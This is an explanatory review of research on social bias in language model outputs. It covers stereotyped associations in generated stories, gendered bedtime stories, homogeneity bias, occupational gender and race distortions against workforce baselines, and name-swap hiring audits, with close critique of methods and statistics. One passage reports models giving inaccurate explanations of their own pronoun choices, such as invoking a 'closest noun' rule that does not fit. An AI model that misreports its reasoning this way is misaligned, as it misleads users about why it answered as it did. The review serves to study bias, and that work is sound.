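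The researchers kept a pair of traits only if its lift was at least 2 and it passed a significance test. The test matters most within a single language, where there are only 36 stories per trait. A model that gave 5% of all characters a certain kind of job would, by chance, give it to five or more of 36 Jewish characters about 3% of the time. Such results would be common among the more than 5,000 possible pairs of traits per model, so the researchers used a stricter significance threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons.

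Lift compares a group with the same model's average character, not with a human baseline, so a lift of 3 is not evidence of amplification. Rare traits can also reach higher lifts than common ones. If more than half of all characters have a low income, no group can reach a lift of 2 for low income, because its share cannot exceed 100%. But if 1% of all characters are illiterate and 3% of farm workers are, the lift is 3 even though 97% of the farm workers can read. This may be one reason why illiteracy appears so often among the links that people rated most harmful.

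### Harmful associations in every model

The researchers recruited 247 adults in the United Kingdom to judge the 1,580 associations that passed these tests in at least one model. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones. Harmful associations made up 15% of the total.

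The raters also said whether each pattern is common in the real world. The table gives the majority view for some of the harmful associations.

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models (of 23) | Common in reality, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 | Yes |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | Yes |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | Yes |
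| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | No |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | Yes |

The two rows about Jewish characters come from different sets of stories, so a model can show one link without the other. The direction of the link also matters for women. Only three models gave women administrative jobs disproportionately often, but the reverse link, from an administrative job to a woman, appeared in all ten languages. Most secretaries in a model's stories can be women even if most of the women in its stories have other jobs.

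Larger models did no better. The median number of harmful associations was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that users rank higher in blind comparisons had slightly more, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Higher-ranked models may include more of the personal details the instructions ask for, which would give the researchers more associations to find. Google's models ranged from 35 to 45 harmful associations, OpenAI's from 22 to 33 and Anthropic's from 21 to 38, but there are too few models per company to treat these differences as reliable.

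Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models inherited these associations from similar training data. This is plausible, but the stories alone cannot confirm it.

The researchers also had the 23 models rate the same associations. The models' average ratings broadly followed the human ones, with a correlation of 0.62. However, the models rated associations involving income, education, religion or age as less harmful than the human raters did, and those involving gender as more harmful. A developer who used a model to screen its own stories would therefore probably miss some of the most common kinds of harmful association.

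### The same prompt in another language

About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English stories, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many harmful associations, as did Spanish and Portuguese stories to a lesser extent. A few associations, such as that between conservative politics and being retired, appeared in every language.

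Part of the reason is that characters' origins vary with the language of the story. Where a character's origin was clear, 84% of characters in Hindi stories came from South Asia and 80% of those in Portuguese stories came from Latin America. In English stories, 37% came from Latin America and 33% from North America.

This helps to explain the surprising link between Christians and basic education. In English stories, 46% of Christian characters came from Latin America, 48% were immigrants and 78% had a low income. In Arabic, Hindi and Chinese stories, fewer than 5% of Christian characters were immigrants, and the models produced fewer harmful associations about Christians. The models seem to associate "Christian" in English with a type of working-class immigrant character who has little education. An association can look like a stereotype about religion when it is mainly about class or migration.

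Le Jeune and colleagues also conclude that models shift their bias toward groups that are minorities where the prompt's language is spoken, but the evidence is more mixed than their summary suggests. English prompts did produce more harmful associations about Latin Americans than prompts in other languages, and French prompts produced more about Jews and sub-Saharan Africans. But of the 26 comparisons with enough data, only seven showed a significant increase, while fifteen showed no clear difference and four showed a decrease, three of them for Christians.

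### Forbidding stereotypes or asking for fairness

In a further experiment with 3,555 prompts, the researchers compared three versions of the instructions. One contained no request about fairness. Another asked for a story "with a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third asked the model to ensure the story was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes.

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes clearly reduced the number of associations, from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but that drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. Forbidding stereotypes therefore probably helps a little, but most of the harmful associations remained.

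The paper's main text says the request for fairness encourages "diverse and inclusive characters", but the request itself never mentions diversity. The experiment therefore cannot show whether asking for diverse characters would work.

### How far to trust the count of harmful associations

All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, and about 90% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country so that the raters would share a frame of reference, but they acknowledge that this group may not recognize stereotypes harmful elsewhere. They therefore regard their counts as minimums, especially for languages other than English.

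The ratings are also noisy, since each comes from about eight people who saw the pair of traits but not the stories. The link between living in a city and having no children had the fifth-highest average harm rating, well above the links between Jewish people and finance. The link between poor health and disability also counts as harmful. A few different raters could have moved such borderline cases into the other category, so small differences between models mean little.

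Some of the associations may also reflect real frequencies. People with little schooling do earn less on average, so a model that writes this into its stories is describing society fairly accurately. The raters thought that most of the harmful associations in the table were common in reality, but the study did not compare the stories with statistics. As the instructions to the raters noted, a pattern can be both accurate and harmful. Still, the links between Jewish people and finance, which most raters considered untrue, are better evidence of stereotyping than the link between low income and basic education.

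Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as an AI security specialist. Such a company benefits when people believe that models need more testing. But the researchers released their stories, ratings and code, so others can check the counts or have people in another country rate the same associations.

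### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

The prompts in *StereoTales* describe the character, while those in *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) vary the listener. They come from someone telling a bedtime story to a daughter or a son, and leave the characters and plot to the model. They also vary the storyteller (12 roles, such as grandmother, uncle and teacher) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). The researchers asked each of 16 models for five stories per combination, 67,200 requests in all, and had 62,873 usable stories after removing refusals and failures. This is a paired-prompt test with equal treatment as its baseline, on the principle that a child's gender doesn't indicate whether the child prefers astronomy or animals.

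The researchers counted words from published dictionaries. Agency words concern acting and achieving, and communion words concern relationships and caring for others. Other lists cover traits such as assertiveness and sociability. The percentage changes in the table are adjusted for the model, storyteller and country.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
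|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

These differences are too small to notice in one story. In a story of 150 words, the gap in agency words is about 0.4 of a word. But the direction was the same for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries, with agency words more frequent and communion words less frequent for sons. Career words were about twice as frequent for sons, but they appeared only 320 times in the whole collection, so that figure is much less informative.

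To combine the two main results, the researchers compared the ratio of agency words to communion words. The ratio was 16.3% higher for sons (1.085 ÷ 0.933 = 1.163). It was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough stories, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 49%. The reason for the higher ratio varied by model. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons and about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and about as many communion words.

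Word counts are only a rough guide to what happens in a story. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories without using the dictionaries. Their judgements of warmth and caring matched the communion counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations were 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, neither distinguishable from zero with so few pairs. The study therefore shows convincingly that models choose different words in stories for sons and for daughters, but not that the heroes of sons' stories do more. The counts also cover every character, and a story for a son may have a girl as its hero.

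The reviewers were all native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, so other readers, including parents, might judge the stories differently. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not compare the stories with human-written ones and do not claim that the model amplifies stereotypes. They cite earlier research that found gender differences in traditional fairy tales, so a parent who chose one of those instead might not get a more equal story.

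### Groups whose members all seem alike

Free writing can also stereotype a group by portraying its members as more alike than the members of other groups, which researchers call homogeneity bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of earlier research, describes GPT-4 stories that paired Chinese characters with references to kung fu, and descriptions of Latina women that often included "passionate", "vibrant" and "curvaceous". These words aren't insults, but repeating them leaves little room for Latina characters with other traits, such as shyness.

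*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of model output, distinguishes such stereotyping from erasure, in which a group hardly appears unless the prompt mentions it. The absence of same-sex couples from the GPT-3.5 stories is an example of erasure. Adding more characters from a group can reduce erasure without reducing stereotyping, because the new characters may all be the same.

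The best-known evidence of homogeneity bias comes from *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), which compared texts that an early version of ChatGPT wrote about different groups of Americans. The texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were consistently more alike than those about White Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but the difference was small and consistent only among African and Hispanic Americans.

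The result may depend partly on how researchers measure similarity. Most early studies used a separate program called an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, and treated texts with similar lists as similar. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the encoder may itself be biased. If it is worse at distinguishing texts about Black characters, those texts will seem more alike than they are.

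The probability of differentiation avoids this problem by comparing the answers directly. It is the chance that two answers drawn at random are different:

probability of differentiation = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each distinct answer. Suppose a model gives characters from one group the hobby of cooking 80% of the time and dancing 20%. The probability is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. If it names four hobbies equally often for another group, the probability is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75, so its answers for the second group are more varied. The paper describes homogeneity bias as brittle, so a gap found with one set of prompts may not appear with another. More recent work cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* again found that models' text about minority identities is more predictable.

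There is stronger evidence that models portray people as too similar to one another. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' answers with those of human participants from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were less varied than the participants' for every group and every type of question. For Black men and women, prompts that used a typical name tended to produce more realistic answers than prompts that stated the group.

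In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten newer models prompts from a Reddit forum where people share short fiction. The models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied. A model's average story can therefore resemble a typical human story even though its stories as a whole are less varied than human ones.

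Adding cultural details may hide this sameness without removing it. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) masked the cultural markers in stories and measured how similar the stories still were. Stories for different nationalities were more than 70% as similar to one another as stories for the same nationality. Much of the plot and wording seems to come from a common template, with the local details filled in.

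*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the most recent test of whether models preserve differences between individuals, compared a model's associations with unfamiliar material to those of about 300 people in each subject area. Neither the people's answers nor the model's differed much by social group, so the model did not exaggerate group differences in this task. But the model's answers varied far less than those of individual people, even when the prompt included information about how a particular person had responded. The paper attributes this to the architecture of language models and argues that better prompts probably can't fix it. That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison used only one model architecture and training could also be the cause.

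## Gender and occupations: when models exaggerate the human pattern

A model that makes nearly every nurse in its stories a woman may be matching the share of women among real nurses or exaggerating it. A group difference counts as amplification only if it is larger in the model's output than in a named human baseline.

For occupations, the difference between jobs is usually the most informative. In the invented example below, both models make 98% of nurses women, so a researcher who tested only nurses could not tell the models apart.

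| | Nurses who are women | Engineers who are women | Difference between the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 88% | 16% | 72 points |
| Model A | 98% | 4% | 94 points |
| Model B | 98% | 60% | 38 points |

Model A amplifies the difference between the jobs, while Model B shifts both jobs towards women and roughly halves the difference. Researchers have used "amplification" for both patterns, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their studies.

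### The doctor, the nurse and "she"

In an early study, Kotek and colleagues claimed that four models released in 2023, which they did not name, exaggerated the human pattern. They wrote 15 sentence patterns like the one about the doctor who phoned the nurse. Each pairs a job that people see as male with a similar job that people see as female, such as pilot and flight attendant. When the sentence contained "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job. When it contained "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. Only 5% of the models' answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous.

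The models relied on stereotypes only when the sentence had no better clue to whom the pronoun referred to. In a control test, the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse". All four models then matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time, even when that went against the stereotype.

To find out where the stereotypes might come from, Kotek and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems and with US labour statistics. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For "he", tau was 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.5 with the labour statistics, so the models' choices put about 83% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 75% in the same order as the statistics. For "she", the figures were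 0.49 and 0.46, too close to show which was the better match.

Tau measures only the order of the jobs, not the size of the differences, so a high tau is not evidence of amplification. The claim of amplification rests on a separate comparison and applies only to women. With "she", the models chose stereotypically female jobs more often, and stereotypically male jobs less often, than either baseline would predict. Kotek and colleagues found no parallel effect for "he". They also found that the models chose a wider range of jobs for men. The models chose 11 occupations at least 20% of the time for "he" but not for "she", and seven for "she" but not for "he".

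This comparison can make a model look far more biased than the workforce, even though its picture of the workforce may be accurate. If 88% of nurses and 46% of doctors are women, and either person is equally likely to be late, the person called "she" is the nurse with a probability of 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.46), or 66%. A reader or model that used these figures and always gave the likelier answer would answer "nurse" every time. The fairest baseline would be people's answers to the same questions, which the study did not include.

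Later research suggests that people would answer differently. *Correct-Detect* (2025) gave people and models both clear and ambiguous pronoun sentences, and reports that people's answers changed markedly when the sentence was ambiguous, while the models' answers barely changed. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) found stereotyped choices in Italian too. ChatGPT chose the manager for "he" 94% of the time and the assistant for "she" 97% of the time. Given a principal and a professor, it preferred the professor for both pronouns, but chose the principal 32% of the time for "he" and only 7% for "she".

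Models' explanations of their own answers can be unreliable, as shown by their replies when asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. In one test sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. A model chose the professor for "he" and the assistant for "she", and justified both choices by saying that the pronoun refers to the closest noun, although the closest noun is "professor" in both versions. More than 20% of the explanations relied on grammar, which cannot determine whom the pronoun refers to in sentences like these. Another reply included an invented character, a fashion model's film-director husband, to whom "he" could refer.

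### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

The audit by van der Linden and colleagues, first released in October 2025, allows a closer comparison with the workforce because the models invent whole populations of workers. The four models, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, produced over 1.5 million profiles. To compare these with the US workforce of 2023, the researchers fitted a curve through the 41 occupations:

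log-odds of a woman = α + β × (share of women in the workforce − 0.36)

The odds are the probability that a profile describes a woman divided by the probability that it describes a man. Taking their logarithm keeps the curve's predictions between 0% and 100%. The formula uses 0.36 because women make up about 36% of workers in the median occupation when the 41 are ranked by their share of women. For that occupation the bracket is zero, so α alone determines the prediction and shows how far the models have shifted towards women or men. β determines how quickly the predicted share of women rises from male-dominated jobs to female-dominated ones. If the predicted share rises faster than the real share, the models exaggerate the differences between jobs.

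For the four models together, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. At the median occupation, the predicted share is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or 29.9%, which is 6.1 percentage points below the workforce share. The table gives predicted shares from the same curve for other occupations.

| Women in the workforce | Women in the profiles, according to the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −15 points |
| 36% | 30% | −6 points |
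| 50% | 73% | +23 points |
| 80% | 99% | +19 points |

The difference between the first and last rows is 60 points in the workforce and 94 points in the profiles, which is amplification in the strict sense. Van der Linden and colleagues give an exaggeration score of +0.17, where zero would mean no exaggeration. Although the score looks modest, the curve is very steep among jobs that men and women do in similar numbers.

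The 6.1-point shortfall is much less informative. The curve crosses the workforce line at about 39% women, so the models under-represent women in jobs below that point and over-represent them above it. The median occupation happens to fall just below that point. The figure also pools models that differed in direction. At the median occupation, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral over-represented women by 7 to 11 points, and only Gemini under-represented them, by 7.6 points.

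Even Gemini's result depends on the method. The main analysis gives less weight to occupations far from the general trend, such as Gemini's engineers and software developers, 78% and 85% of whom were women, against 15% and 20% in the workforce. The paper's ordinary regression gives these occupations full weight, and its curve for Gemini gives about 37% women at the median occupation, almost exactly the real figure. The audit is therefore poor evidence that models leave women out overall. It is good evidence that they exaggerate differences between jobs, although Gemini hardly did so, with a score of 0.05.

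Much of the exaggeration comes from models repeatedly choosing the same gender for an occupation. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all profiles the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. A model that always picks the majority gender portrays a job that is 60% female as 100% female, even if its estimate of the real share is correct. A low sampling temperature would strengthen this effect.

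In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, however, most profiles had the gender that is the minority in the workforce. In 20 of these cases, most profiles were of women. Women are 23% of American chefs but were the majority of chefs in all four models' profiles. The profiles also included salaries, and the models understated the pay gap between men and women. Across the 25 occupations with usable data, men in the workforce earned a median of $7,592 more than women in the same job. The median gap in the profiles was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini.

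### Race: some groups inflated, one nearly absent

The same method gives larger distortions for race. The table shows the pooled results, with each group's median occupation defined by its own share of the workforce.

| Group | Average difference across all jobs | Difference at the median job | Exaggeration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points | +1.13 |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points | +0.43 |
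| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points | +2.10 |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points | −0.89 |

For Black workers, the score is negative because the models flatten differences between jobs by leaving Black workers out of nearly all of them. In GPT-4, the exceptions included security guards and bus drivers. At the median occupation, Black people make up about 11% of the workforce and, according to the curve, about 0.3% of the profiles. All four models fell short by roughly 11 points. A researcher who looked only for exaggerated stereotypes would miss this result, or even count it as an improvement, since a negative score is normally a good sign.

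The pattern for Asian workers was the opposite. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral slightly under-represented them at the median job but greatly over-represented them in a few professions. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 percentage points above the real share. Averaged across all jobs, the models over-represented Asian workers, both because of these extremes and because Gemini over-represented them more generally. The clearest stereotype for Hispanic workers was the housekeeper, where the four models exceeded the real share by about 48 percentage points.

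Racial variety and accuracy need separate measurements. Gemini's profiles were nearly as racially varied as the real workforce, but they were not more accurate. At the median job, Gemini under-represented White workers by 44 points, the largest gap of the four models, and 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

The shortfall of White workers is partly due to how workers are labeled. US statistics count a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, so the real shares add up to more than 100%. The prompt also allowed several labels, but the models used more than one in fewer than 1% of profiles. A White Hispanic cook whom a model labels only "Hispanic" is therefore missing from the White count. This probably affects the Black figures much less, since most Hispanic Americans in these statistics report their race as White.

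### More women, but the same order of jobs

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the audit. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a main character with a given job, and to give that character a full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred the character's gender from the name, and its results matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked.

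At least 80% of the stories were about women in 35 occupations and about men in only five. In every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, compared with 47% in the workforce. Yet when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by share of men, the order was still stereotyped. For all ten models, it matched people's ratings better than it matched the labour statistics. GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics, and the gap was wider for most other models.

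Both studies can be right, because a model can raise the share of women in almost every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. The choice of occupations explains much of the remaining difference. Women are 36% of workers in the audit's median occupation but about 53% in the story study's. For a job with 53% women, the audit's pooled curve predicts about 80% women in the profiles, close to what Chen and colleagues found. The match may be partly luck, since the studies used different models and prompts, but it shows that the 6.1-point shortfall and the surplus of women in stories need not conflict.

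There are two reasons for some caution about the claim that models follow people's beliefs more closely than reality. Chen and colleagues and Kotek and colleagues both used ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, so the two studies are not independent on this point. The labour statistics are also coarser than the ratings. For example, they group writers and authors together, while people rated the two jobs separately. Because such jobs have no separate official figures, a model that ranks them differently may match the statistics less well, even if its ranking agrees with the ratings.

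A ranking also can't show whether a model amplifies the real difference between jobs. If 60% of the carpenters and 99% of the nurses in a model's output were women, the order would still be stereotyped, but the gap between the two jobs would be much smaller than in reality. The story study mainly found a shift towards women, with occupations still in a stereotyped order.

### Younger women on invented résumés

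Models may also distort what the workers in a job are like. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT's GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. The prompts covered 54 occupations and used 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. With occupation held constant, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers gave no name and let the model choose the gender, the men were still 1.3 years older on average.

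The baseline is the US census, which has shown no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce since 2009, so even a gap of 1.6 years is an exaggeration. But the census does not publish ages by gender for individual occupations, so there may be real gaps in some of the 54 jobs. The difference in experience may not be a separate bias, because someone 1.6 years younger would normally have worked for less time.

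In another part of the study, Guilbeault and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who thought an occupation was mostly female gave estimates 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. ChatGPT's gap was no larger than this, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. There is therefore no sign that the model exaggerates the popular belief, even though it exaggerates the age difference in the workforce.

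The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years, the difference is 1.2 points, which could matter in a close ranking but not in most others. Older men received the highest scores, while young women scored better than young men. Because ChatGPT had also written the résumés, they differed in more than the applicant's name, so the result is weaker evidence of decision bias than a test in which only the names differed.

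### What survives a change of baseline, task or model

The most durable finding is that models put women in some jobs more often than others, in a stereotyped order. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training. They asked for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. The fitted odds imply that if half of the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries and 0.6% of the carpenters would be. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covers 22 models, reports that newer ones such as Llama 4 still link pronouns with stereotyped jobs. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), 12 models, including some from the GPT-5 family, each invented 10,000 people. All 12 clustered women in creative and caring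 work, though to very different degrees.

The overall share of women changes much more. Every stage of post-training made OLMo 3 more likely to write about a woman, and the final version's odds of doing so were 3.14 times those of the base model, which had only been through pretraining. For a job in which the base model wrote about women half the time, the final version would do so 76% of the time. The older GPT-2 XL, which had no such post-training, made 82% of the main characters men in the test by Chen and colleagues. But pretraining does not always produce too many men, since Gadhia and colleagues found that even the base version of OLMo 3 wrote about a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations they first considered.

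Changing the task can also reverse the imbalance. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that, without other context, "he" was the most likely pronoun in most of the ten open models for jobs such as accountant, administrator, baker and chef. *ProText* (2026), which tests models on long texts, found that they defaulted to masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker". A claim that models favour women, or men, therefore holds only for a particular kind of request.

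Whether models exaggerate the difference between jobs depends heavily on the baseline. There is good evidence that they exaggerate it relative to the US workforce, at least for invented workers and for three of the four models in the audit. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a different baseline, the text that an earlier OLMo model had learned from. Across 220 occupations, the average distance from an even split between men and women was 25 points in a sample of that text (equivalent to a job that is 75% male or 75% female) and 35 points in the base model's output.

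The two versions with post-training had averages of 21 and 25 points. The second figure equals that of the training text, but the text favoured men in most jobs, while that version of the model favoured women. Thaler and colleagues also define amplification as a rise in the average share of women, which is a shift in the terms used here. Their results by type of job come closer to showing exaggeration. Compared with the text, the base model reduced women's share most in farming and manual work and raised it most in cleaning.

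Comparisons with people doing the same task give much less support for amplification. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) built networks from people's and models' word associations and measured how strongly words for women and men activated stereotyped adjectives. People showed stronger gender stereotypes than Mistral, Llama 3 or Claude Haiku. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had nine young adults at a French university guess people's gender from details of their lives. The models linked manual and business occupations with men slightly less strongly than the participants did, but a sample of nine is too small to be conclusive.

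The exception comes from a second task in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, in which models predict other people's answers. In several subject areas, a simple classifier could tell which group GPT-4o mini's predicted answers were meant to come from more than 90% of the time, far more often than with real people's answers. The groups were not only men and women, so this is indirect evidence about gender, but it suggests that models exaggerate most when they have to say what a group is like.

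Four models from three countries invented almost no Black workers, but this was tested with only one prompt and one set of statistics. The age gap in résumés has been checked even less, on one 2024 model and against a census that lacks figures for individual jobs. Repeating both tests with several prompts and current models, and asking people to invent workers too, would show whether either pattern is a general form of amplification.

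## Judgements about people when only the name or group changes

Models also judge people described in a prompt, as when an employer asks for scores of job applicants or a user asks who was wrong in a quarrel. Such a judgement can show decision bias if it depends on the person's group. Several early hiring tests found preferences for White applicants. Recent tests more often find small preferences for women and Black applicants, or no preference, though one from November 2026 found that models estimate higher salaries for men.

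### Identical files, different names

Economists developed the standard method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names typical of White Americans and others under names typical of Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the first group and 6.5% of the second (figures from Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

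To test a model, researchers give it the same file under different names. Gao and colleagues had 14 models answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The measure is:

gap = share of White-named applicants accepted − share of Black-named applicants accepted

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named applicants ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024). If race made no difference, those 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

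Names can suggest social class as well as race and gender. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that the social class models inferred from the test names closely followed race. Models may therefore treat names differently partly because of class. The choice of cue also matters, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. For example, name tests would miss the harsh judgements that older models made of people who wrote in African American English.

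### How one point changes a shortlist

A small gap in average scores can have a large effect when an employer interviews only applicants above a cut-off. In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the average is 75 in group A and 74 in group B.

| Score needed | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | B's number as a share of A's |
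|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 500 | 421 | 84% |
| 80 | 159 | 115 | 72% |
| 85 | 23 | 14 | 61% |

The gap in average scores is one point in every row. Under a US rule of thumb, regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The model passes at a cut-off of 75 and fails at 80 and 85. Higher cut-offs widen the relative gap because a one-point shift removes a greater share of the few people who score that high.

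### Three early audits

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three encoders, which turn texts into numbers, to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Because these models were not chat assistants, the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would judge the same résumés.

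Retrieval models of this kind may also react to almost any edit. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that edits unrelated to demographics could affect rankings about as much as changing race or gender did. A large difference in ranking between two names is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the researcher also tests unrelated edits.

Two early audits of chat models had conflicting results for Black women. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts an audit with 42 prompt templates in which Black women received the least favourable advice. An, Huang, Lin and Tai, who describe their audit in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100, and Black women received the highest scores. The researchers randomly assigned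 experience, education and skills to the résumés, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. All five models favoured women, and most penalized Black men. With equal numbers of men and women, GPT-3.5's average score for Black applicants would be only about 0.07 points below its average for White applicants. A test of race alone would therefore have shown little of either the advantage for Black women or the penalty for Black men.

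The result for GPT-3.5 did not depend on a few unusual résumés. The preprint *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the analysis on 500 random subsets, each containing a fifth of the data. The estimated advantage for Black women was above 0.2 points in more than 99% of them. At a cut-off score of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, GPT-3.5's scores would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

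Researchers at the University of Washington had 528 participants choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems. The participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed the systems' biases when given biased recommendations. Having an employer review a model's recommendations may therefore fail to correct its bias.

### Replications from 2026

Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. The largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

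An applicant's particular name could affect a model's decision far more often than the average gap between groups suggests. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. That works out to about 2,180 pairs in which it chose the Black-named applicant and about 1,460 in which it chose the White-named applicant.

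Morla and colleagues also found small effects in hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in every test with a statistically reliable difference. An earlier draft of their paper had mistakenly reported a substantial disparity because they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the spread of two, so an unbiased model would produce a ratio close to the draft's figure of roughly 2.4.

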